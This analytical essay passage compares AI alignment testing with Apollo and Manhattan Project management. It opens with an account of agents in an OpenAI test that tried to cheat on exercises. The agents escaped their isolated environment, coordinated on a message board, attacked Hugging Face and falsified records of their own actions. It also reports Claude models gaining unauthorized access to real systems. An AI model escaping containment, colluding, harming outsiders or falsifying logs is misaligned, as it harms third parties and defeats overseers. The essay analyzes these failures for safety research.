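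The attack appears to have started as an attempt to cheat. Of the 898 exercises, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of those were accidentally impossible. According to OpenAI, 93 percent of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board during the incident came from this group. Many agents found a way to produce the right answer without doing the exercise, but they wrongly believed the scoring program would check how they got it. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the scoring program did not check how agents got their answers, so the attack did not raise their scores.

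Some agents recognized that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. Others refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. Their behavior varied this much even though all of them were in the same kind of test and many were copies of the same model, so a few good runs would have been poor evidence of how the rest would behave.

OpenAI had tested the isolated environment beforehand, but the agents used previously unknown security flaws. The precautions depended on an estimate of what the agents could do, which the test was partly meant to measure, just as Castle Bravo's danger zone depended on an estimate of the bomb's yield.

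The message board also undermined the assumption that separate runs don't affect one another. METR found that the agents achieved things together that they could not have achieved alone, so a test of one isolated agent would have underestimated what they could do. Carlsmith's worry about AIs taking over together involves the same problem on a far larger scale.

Investigators couldn't fully trust their evidence either. A rocket's telemetry can be incomplete or wrong, but the rocket doesn't alter it. Some AI agents looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and METR found small falsifications in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated.

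METR's account has other limits. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the period they would examine and could remove confidential details from their report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from the removals METR identifies in the report. The investigators also had far more material than they could read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

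### Why the test was more dangerous than ordinary use

OpenAI had deliberately run the models with fewer safeguards than its public products have, to find out what they could do. It would have learned little about their hacking ability if they had refused to hack. But later experiments suggested that the instructions and controls used in ChatGPT could make the agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems during the exercises. In this respect, the test was more dangerous than normal operation, like the Apollo 1 countdown.

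OpenAI also didn't monitor these agents' written reasoning, although it did in much of its other work. It says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That may be true, but the company improved this monitoring during its investigation, specifically for the behavior in this incident.

OpenAI had earlier chances to stop. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet. When the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the people who handled it didn't understand the board's significance. Their repair happened to erase the board, but the agents soon built another after the tests restarted. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

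After OpenAI publicly acknowledged its role on 21 July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that an outside organization's misconfigured test environment let the models reach the internet. Anthropic had also switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards for the tests.

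The same post describes a separate incident that the UK's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August. Its testers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorized actions online. The testers had relied on the model to stay within its task, so better isolation would not have helped.

These incidents show a risk of running AI tests in such large numbers. Even if each run has only a small chance of harming outsiders, a hundred thousand runs make some harm likely.

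Anthropic wrote that its pre-release checks "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests for this behavior, including a misconfigured hacking exercise that a model can't solve within the rules.

### The pauses that followed

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs and tests continued, and that outside experts estimated the computing cost of investigating the attack at $4 million to $15 million. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 26 August.

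The attack was one reason. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also cited early evidence that Astra, a model the company was preparing, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its own safety rules. OpenAI was therefore responding partly to what Astra might be able to do, before it had caused any comparable incident.

Anthropic stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). It also suspended the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning for several weeks. OODA Loop's article of the same title adds that most of this training had resumed by the time of the announcement, while some high-risk tasks were waiting for a manual review or better monitoring.

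These pauses are useful evidence about whether developers will take time for repairs. They roughly fit the guess that a leading company might stop for a month but not for a year. But both companies paused after a failure that had harmed outsiders and become public, so the pauses are weaker evidence of how long they would wait over a worrying result that only they knew about, or over a fault that took a year to understand.

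OpenAI also now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the incident, uses tools in reinforcement learning or in a test. For the most serious alerts, staff have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

### From current systems to superhuman ones

The best forecasts of AI behavior so far come from replaying ordinary use, and they depend on the future resembling the past. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming the method would still work if a new model could suddenly do much more than its predecessors. They also note that a disaster that happens once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. The chance of seeing it would be about 10 percent.

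One proposal is to sample more of the conversations where trouble is most likely, then correct the estimated failure rate for the uneven sampling. This could help with rare failures if the conditions that cause them already occur in the data. The data doesn't include a real chance to take control of the world, and inventing one would lose the main advantage of real conversations, which is that they give the AI so little reason to suspect a test.

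Monitoring has a similar limit. The automated grader in OpenAI's study could detect some kinds of deception only because models still tend to reveal their intentions in their written reasoning. Williams and colleagues expect that future models might reason less clearly, omit important steps or learn to hide their intentions.

These gaps matter for safety cases, which some industries require. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a particular setting. Li and colleagues think a safety case built on a test the AI can recognize has to allow for the possibility that the AI behaved differently because of the test. For a superhuman system, the safety case would also have to explain why good behavior in confinement should continue outside it.

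Current systems' test failures are easier to interpret than their passes. The Hugging Face attack showed that agents pursuing a score could escape a test environment that its designers had checked, cooperate without permission and harm outsiders. A more capable system could presumably do the same at least as well, unless people improved its motives or the barriers around it. Because the agents were trying to cheat on an exercise, their behavior isn't good evidence that a superhuman AI would want to rule anybody, but it weakens the idea that an AI has to want power before it will break into other people's computers.

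Both sides of the argument about learning before the critical attempt could cite the incident. Developers discovered a serious problem while they could still recover from it, and they changed their methods, as Christiano and Marks would hope. But they also failed to act on clear signs for more than a month, and the isolation failed the first time it faced agents this capable and persistent. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, written by one of the investigators and published in Planned Obsolescence, calls the attack a major warning that might be the last. OpenAI also called it a warning shot, and could treat it as one partly because it could still lock away the model responsible.

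## Which lessons of large integration programs hold without a full-scale test

The space historian Stephen Johnson argues in *The Secret of Apollo* that large space programs succeeded through "systems management", a set of methods for coordinating engineers, scientists and contractors. In the passages quoted by NASA's *ASK Bookshelf* (2013), he includes testing among these methods, along with inspections, written records and control over design changes. George Mueller, who brought all-up testing to Apollo, also made NASA's centers do more testing on the ground. An alignment program that copied Apollo's management without its final tests would be copying only part of that management.

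The other practices vary in how well they would work without a full-scale test. Two teams can compare their interface drawings without launching anything, but a manager choosing among three designs needs some way to tell which is best.

### Controlling interfaces and changes

Apollo's program director, Samuel Phillips, introduced configuration management throughout the program. Every part has an approved description, and engineers have to check how a proposed change would affect other parts before they make it. Lichtgarn, in a review also titled *The Secret of Apollo*, quotes Johnson's judgment that configuration management "formed the heart of Apollo's system".

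The European Launcher Development Organisation (ELDO) had much weaker controls. Its member countries were building a rocket together, but they withheld technical details about interfaces from one another because of national jealousies. Khan's *Book Review Assignment*, a student review of Johnson's book, attributes all but one of the rocket's failures to poor communication. A separate European organization used American management methods and NASA's help to build satellites that worked extremely well. The comparison is imperfect because satellites and rockets pose different engineering problems. Still, ELDO's engineers could have found many mismatches without a launch by exchanging drawings.

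Interface control therefore still works well without a full-scale test, and AI developers could use it to catch mismatches like those between OpenAI's replay software and its real product. Under the same discipline, developers would treat a retrained model as a changed part whose earlier test results may no longer apply.

But a change review covers only the dangers that somebody has thought of. Lichtgarn reports that the investigators of the Apollo 1 fire found no flaw in this basic way of organizing the program, even though NASA had classed the fatal countdown as non-hazardous. Also, nobody can draw the interfaces inside a trained AI, and even good records of its retraining won't show whether its aims changed.

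### Independent review

Reviewers can also work without a final test, because they check other people's reasoning and records. Dieter Grau's staff found many small errors in Apollo 8's rocket just by checking it again.

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, describes how such review might work if the US government took over the development of AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas. She takes no position on whether the government should do so. Her design includes a board of technical experts with legal power to stop the training of a new model, and a team that estimates the risk of catastrophe and is separate from the people managing that risk. Staff who disagree with a decision could raise their concern through a dissent channel, where it would have to be resolved, and someone else would argue their case so that they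 could stay anonymous.

She also wants a fast route for urgent warnings, modeled on CRITIC, a US intelligence system set up in 1959. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time that critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. OpenAI might have benefited from a similar system in 2026, when its staff noticed agents using a message board weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

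The lesson about independent review mostly holds without a full-scale test, but reviewers have less evidence. The team that reviewed the damage to Orion's heat shield had evidence from a shield that had flown, but before Artemis I it would have had only the misleading ground tests.

### Margin and redundancy

*On Uncertainty, Ambiguity, and Complexity in Project Management* (Pich, Loch and De Meyer, 2002) helps explain when margin works. It models a project's payoff as depending on the state of the world and the team's actions. The team has adequate information if it can distinguish all the states that would change the payoff, and if its picture of cause and effect allows for what will actually happen. The team can then plan ahead, adding spare time and money and preparing responses to the problems it foresees. The paper's example is the construction of a cruise ship in St. Nazaire, where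 the difficulty was coordinating hundreds of subcontractors and the design held few surprises.

Many projects also face what engineers call "unknown unknowns", influences that nobody on the team has thought of. A team can't calculate how much margin it needs against these, but margin may help anyway, as it did when the Space Shuttle's body flap could move further than anyone had expected it would need to. The engineers knew how much extra movement they were giving the flap. It is harder to know how much margin extra monitors add when watching an AI, because doubling their number doesn't double the margin if the AI can fool all of them in the same way.

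A full-scale test also shows how much margin is left, as *Columbia*'s buckled strut did. Passing every test in confinement gives no comparable measure of how close an AI is to misbehaving outside.

Another possible defense is close attention during operation. The crews of aircraft carriers and nuclear power plants learn to notice small departures from normal and contain them before they spread. *Management of Novel Projects under Conditions of High Uncertainty* (De Meyer, Loch and Pich, 2006) argues that this works for a system with a steady state to return to, which a new project doesn't have. Margin and redundancy protect less without a full-scale test, especially against the faults that developers understand least.

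### Committing in stages

Large programs often divide work into stages and decide after each one whether to continue. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes checkpoints at which AI developers would have to present a safety case before continuing. Developers would also report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever they increased effective computing power by a set amount, and whenever a model showed any of a list of worrying abilities.

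An early checkpoint doesn't need a full-scale test. If a method fails on a weak AI, its developers have good reason to stop and reconsider. The last checkpoint is harder because approval depends on the evidence the missing test would have supplied. It can still be useful if the developers must show that the system is safe and the leaders are willing to refuse. James Webb gave Apollo's managers a real alternative when he approved a crew for the third Saturn V, because the rocket could have flown with a dummy spacecraft instead. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a government project to keep the option of giving up on building AGI quickly, which would be a much more painful fallback.

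The early programs apparently did not owe their success to formal stages. *Lost Roots*, a history of project management, argues that the major projects of the 1940s and 1950s began with missions beyond what was then possible, and that their teams found solutions along the way. The modern system of stages assumes that a team can define its mission and product clearly at the start.

The Manhattan Project's leaders took care to keep decisions reversible. When J. Robert Oppenheimer gave up on the plutonium gun in July 1944, he told General Groves that the laboratory should close the work down in a way that could be reversed. For the next month, the laboratory was to stay ready to resume the work with no more than a month's delay. Developers could keep most decisions about AI reversible too, but not the decision to give a superhuman system a real chance to take over.

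### Building before the design is settled

In October 1942, Groves asked scientists in Chicago how accurately they could estimate the amount of plutonium or uranium needed for a bomb. He expected them to say within 25 or 50 percent, but they said within a factor of ten. Lenfle (2011), in *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*, retells Groves's complaint that he was like a caterer who had to prepare for between ten and a thousand guests.

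Groves built the factories before anyone knew they would work. The chemical company DuPont designed the plutonium works at Hanford while scientists were still doing the underlying research and other engineers were building a smaller plant at Oak Ridge. "Always we assumed success long before there was any real basis for the assumption," Groves wrote. If the assumption had been wrong, the country would have lost a great deal of money and some time during a war.

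De Meyer and colleagues describe an industrial project that took a similar risk. In 1997, the American mining company Cleveland Cliffs and the German firm Lurgi began building Circored, a plant to turn iron ore into briquettes using hot, pressurized hydrogen. Lurgi had proved the process only at laboratory scale. The first phase of the start-up, at reduced temperature and pressure, went very well in February 1999. Then problems appeared one after another, as each repair let the process run just far enough to reveal the next one downstream.

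The companies had listed the risks in detail beforehand, but few of the listed problems occurred, and most of the problems that did occur were unexpected. For each repair, workers spent days cooling the plant, removing the explosive hydrogen and heating everything up again. The plant finally reached full operation in March 2001, a success that competing technologies never matched. The companies could keep going because they could repair the plant after each failure.

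This practice fails for a superhuman AI if "building" means building the AI itself. Building a half-understood factory wastes money, but an AI built that way may be able to act on its own before anyone has worked out how to align it. Developers can safely start early on other things, such as secure test environments and better monitoring. They would then have to avoid treating the money spent on that work as a reason to go ahead with the AI.

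### Several approaches at once

The Manhattan Project's leaders also pursued several solutions to the same problem in parallel. By 1941, scientists had identified seven ways to separate the type of uranium a bomb needs. In spring 1942, James Conant wrote that five looked about equally promising, and that anyone who dropped some of them might be "betting on the slower horse unconsciously". The project eventually used three. At Los Alamos, the gun design had priority, implosion was the backup, and a small group studied the hydrogen bomb for the longer term.

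Implosion, the backup design, saved the plutonium program in 1944. According to Lenfle, the first reactor-made plutonium underwent spontaneous fission five times as often as an earlier sample made with a particle accelerator. That ruled out the plutonium gun, and within two weeks Oppenheimer had reorganized the laboratory around implosion.

Trying several approaches in parallel can therefore work without a full-scale test when a smaller-scale measurement like this one reliably eliminates the bad approaches, though the implosion design still needed the full-scale Trinity test.

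Lenfle traces the theory to economists at the RAND Corporation, a research organization that advised the Air Force. One of them, Richard Nelson, argued in 1959 that parallel development makes most sense when people know too little to choose confidently and have too little time to try the options one after another. He thought that if time isn't pressing, they should do more background research before developing anything. RAND's researchers also found that the benefit of adding approaches fell off quickly after three or four.

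Pich and colleagues call this strategy "selectionism", and their formula for it makes the need for a test plain. If a team tries *m* approaches and the *i*-th has payoff Π*ᵢ*, the team ends up with

max(Π₁, Π₂, …, Π*ₘ*)

The team can choose the best approach only after it has seen the payoffs. Pich and colleagues compare this to species that cope with a changing world by having many slightly different offspring, some of which happen to survive. Biological selection can tolerate many failures because the death of one offspring doesn't usually endanger the rest of the species. But a failed approach to aligning a superhuman AI might harm everyone, including the people working on the other approaches.

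The main alternative is trial and error, in which a team follows one approach and changes it as new information comes in. Sommer and Loch compared the two strategies in a simulation in *Selectionism and Learning in Projects with Complexity and Unforeseeable Uncertainty* (2004). They represented the possible designs as a rugged landscape, where height stands for performance and a team looks for higher ground nearby. The team can get stuck on a small hill, so starting from several places at once ought to help.

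In Sommer and Loch's simulation, trial-and-error learning did better than parallel approaches when a project faced unforeseeable influences and the team could not run its trials in a realistic environment. They also found that unforeseeable influences could make the best number of parallel trials fall, rather than rise, as a project became more complex, because each trial revealed less and less about how the design would really perform.

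*Managing Complexity and Unforeseeable Uncertainty in Startup Companies* checked these ideas against 58 new companies in Shanghai. Trial and error had the most potential when unforeseeable uncertainty was high. Parallel approaches did better when the business was also highly complex, but only if the company could wait to choose until it had seen how each option performed in the market.

For alignment, the realistic environment would be one in which a superhuman AI has a real chance to take over. If that is unavailable, this research supports adjusting one approach in light of experience rather than running a contest between several. That support is modest, because a startup that chooses badly loses its investors' money and somebody else can try again. Pich and colleagues also warn that trial and error breaks down when the feedback a team receives is too expensive or too poor to learn from.

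### Choosing among three approaches

Suppose researchers have three independent approaches to alignment, each with a 30 percent chance of being sound. With a decisive test, one that sound approaches always pass and unsound ones always fail, they will find a sound approach unless all three are unsound. The chance of finding one is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 percent.

Now suppose that half of unsound approaches also pass, and that the researchers choose at random among those that pass. Each approach has a 30 percent chance of being sound and passing, and a 35 percent chance of being unsound and passing. So 30 in every 65 approaches that pass are sound, or about 46 percent. All three approaches fail about 4 percent of the time, so the overall chance of using a sound one is about 44 percent. Without a test, the researchers have to choose at random among all their approaches, and the chance is 30 percent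 however many they have.

| Evidence before choosing | They use a sound approach | They use an unsound approach | They reject all three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decisive test | 66% | 0% | 34% |
| Test that half of unsound approaches pass | 44% | 52% | 4% |
| No test | 30% | 70% | 0% |

The decisive test is most valuable when none of the approaches is sound, because the researchers find out and can stop. With the weaker test, they go ahead with an unsound approach more than half the time, reassured that it passed.

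Trying more approaches does not make up for a weak test. Ten approaches would raise the chance of using a sound one to 97 percent with the decisive test, but only to 46 percent with the weaker one. If the researchers kept the original three approaches and added a second test that also catches half of unsound approaches, the chance would rise to 54 percent, provided the two tests' errors were independent. They might not be, because an AI that recognized both as tests could pass both for that reason.

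The approaches may also share a weakness. Suppose all three depend on one assumption about how AIs learn, which has an even chance of being true. Each approach has a 60 percent chance of being sound if the assumption is true and no chance if it is false. Each still has a 30 percent chance overall, but even a decisive test would now find a sound approach only 47 percent of the time.

Researching several approaches in parallel can be worthwhile even without a good way to choose among them. Lenfle cites the engineering researcher D. L. Marples, who thought that people usually need to attempt at least two very different solutions before they can see what the problem is. Researchers who studied only one approach to alignment might mistake its difficulties for the difficulty of alignment itself.

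### Combining approaches

Researchers might combine several approaches instead of choosing one. The Manhattan Project did this in 1944, when none of its methods for separating uranium was working well enough. Oppenheimer suggested adding thermal diffusion, a method the project had discarded but the Navy had kept studying. It could enrich uranium only slightly, but another plant could enrich the product further. Groves gave a contractor 90 days to build 21 copies of the Navy's experimental plant. By April 1945, uranium was passing through three processes in turn, although the project's leaders had originally treated the methods as competitors.

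Lenfle explains that combining the plants worked because their interfaces were simple. Each plant produced the same material at a different level of enrichment, and the plants didn't otherwise affect one another. Engineers could test the combination by measuring the uranium it produced. They had no similar way to combine the gun and implosion designs, so the project developed each into a finished bomb.

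AI developers could combine methods in layers, for example by training a model to be honest, monitoring what it does and limiting its access to other computers. If any one layer is enough to prevent a catastrophe, and each has an independent 30 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 66 percent. This is the same chance as in the decisive test, but the developers would not have to know which layer was sound. If all three had to work, the chance would be less than 3 percent.

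But the layers might interfere with one another. If developers trained a model until its monitor stopped raising alarms, they might teach it to hide its behavior from the monitor. The combination would then have a fault that neither method had alone, as with Mars Polar Lander's legs and software. A 20 percent chance of a fatal interaction would lower the 66 percent to 53 percent.

Developers therefore need to test the safeguards together as well as separately, and they can do much of this with weaker AIs. They could check whether training made a monitor less reliable, or whether one safeguard accidentally disabled another. It would be much harder to find out whether a superhuman AI could defeat all the safeguards at once.

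### A Manhattan Project for AI

In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" so that the United States would acquire AGI first. A program to align AGI, rather than build it, could have quite different priorities.

Hastings-Woodhouse's design for a government AGI project includes something close to a Manhattan Project for alignment. It would assign a separate team to each line of alignment research, because nobody knows which will work, if any. The teams would meet regularly and could merge if one direction looked especially promising. She also suggests tracking how hard alignment proves to be. Repeated failures to stop AIs from deceiving people or cheating on their tasks should make the project's researchers more pessimistic, while methods that kept working as models grew could justify more hope.

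These are sensible ways to learn from weaker systems, but merging around a promising direction means selecting it, and that selection will be only as reliable as the evidence that the direction is promising. Hastings-Woodhouse herself cautions that trial and error may not be possible for AIs more powerful than people.

One objection to the comparison is that Groves's methods were designed for speed. He built factories early and paid for competing solutions because he feared that Germany would get the bomb first. By Nelson's reasoning, people who can wait should do more basic research instead. An alignment program could also face real competition, but if it hurried as Groves did without checking whether it had to, it would give up time it might badly need.

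The Manhattan Project also had clear measures of success. Its scientists could measure how enriched the uranium was and how large the explosion had been, whereas AI researchers have no agreed way to measure whether a superhuman AI is aligned. The difference was smaller in the early stages of the work. In *Experimenting in the Unknown*, Gillier and Lenfle found that the people who developed the implosion bomb also started with too little theory, inadequate instruments and no established organization, and had to work out their experimental methods as they went.

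Using a famous success as the model may also make large programs look more dependable than they are. De Meyer and colleagues cite a study of 60 large engineering projects in which 45 percent met most of their objectives and 20 percent were abandoned. The Manhattan Project had the president's full support and almost unlimited resources, which few other programs will have.

### Whether weaker systems are good enough

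The strongest argument that the lessons transfer is that most of the learning in these programs happened before the final test. Los Alamos abandoned the plutonium gun because of a laboratory measurement, and Oak Ridge found the right order for its uranium plants by watching how they performed. AI researchers can experiment far more cheaply and often than either could. They can make thousands of copies of a weak AI, deliberately give some of them bad aims, and see which methods detect or correct the problem. If what they learn still holds as AIs become more capable, researchers could rule out bad approaches, discover how safeguards interact, and reach the critical attempt with little left untested, as Apollo 11 did.

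The strongest argument against applying these lessons to AI is that experiments on weaker systems may miss the faults that matter. Circored's process had worked in the laboratory, and its start-up went well until the plant approached full temperature and pressure. The companies then needed two years to repair the full-scale plant. Developers of a superhuman AI might not discover their first serious unforeseen problem until the AI could already resist correction. If every approach had passed the same misleading tests, neither pursuing several approaches in parallel nor carefully reviewing the tests would help them.

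The plutonium samples support both sides. Early experiments misled the scientists because the small sample from the accelerator made the gun design look more workable than it was. But they discovered the mistake more than a year before anyone had a plutonium bomb to drop, because a prototype reactor at Oak Ridge supplied more realistic material in April 1944. For alignment, much depends on whether there will be an AI that plays the role of that reactor, advanced enough to show the problems of a superhuman AI but still weak enough for people to control.
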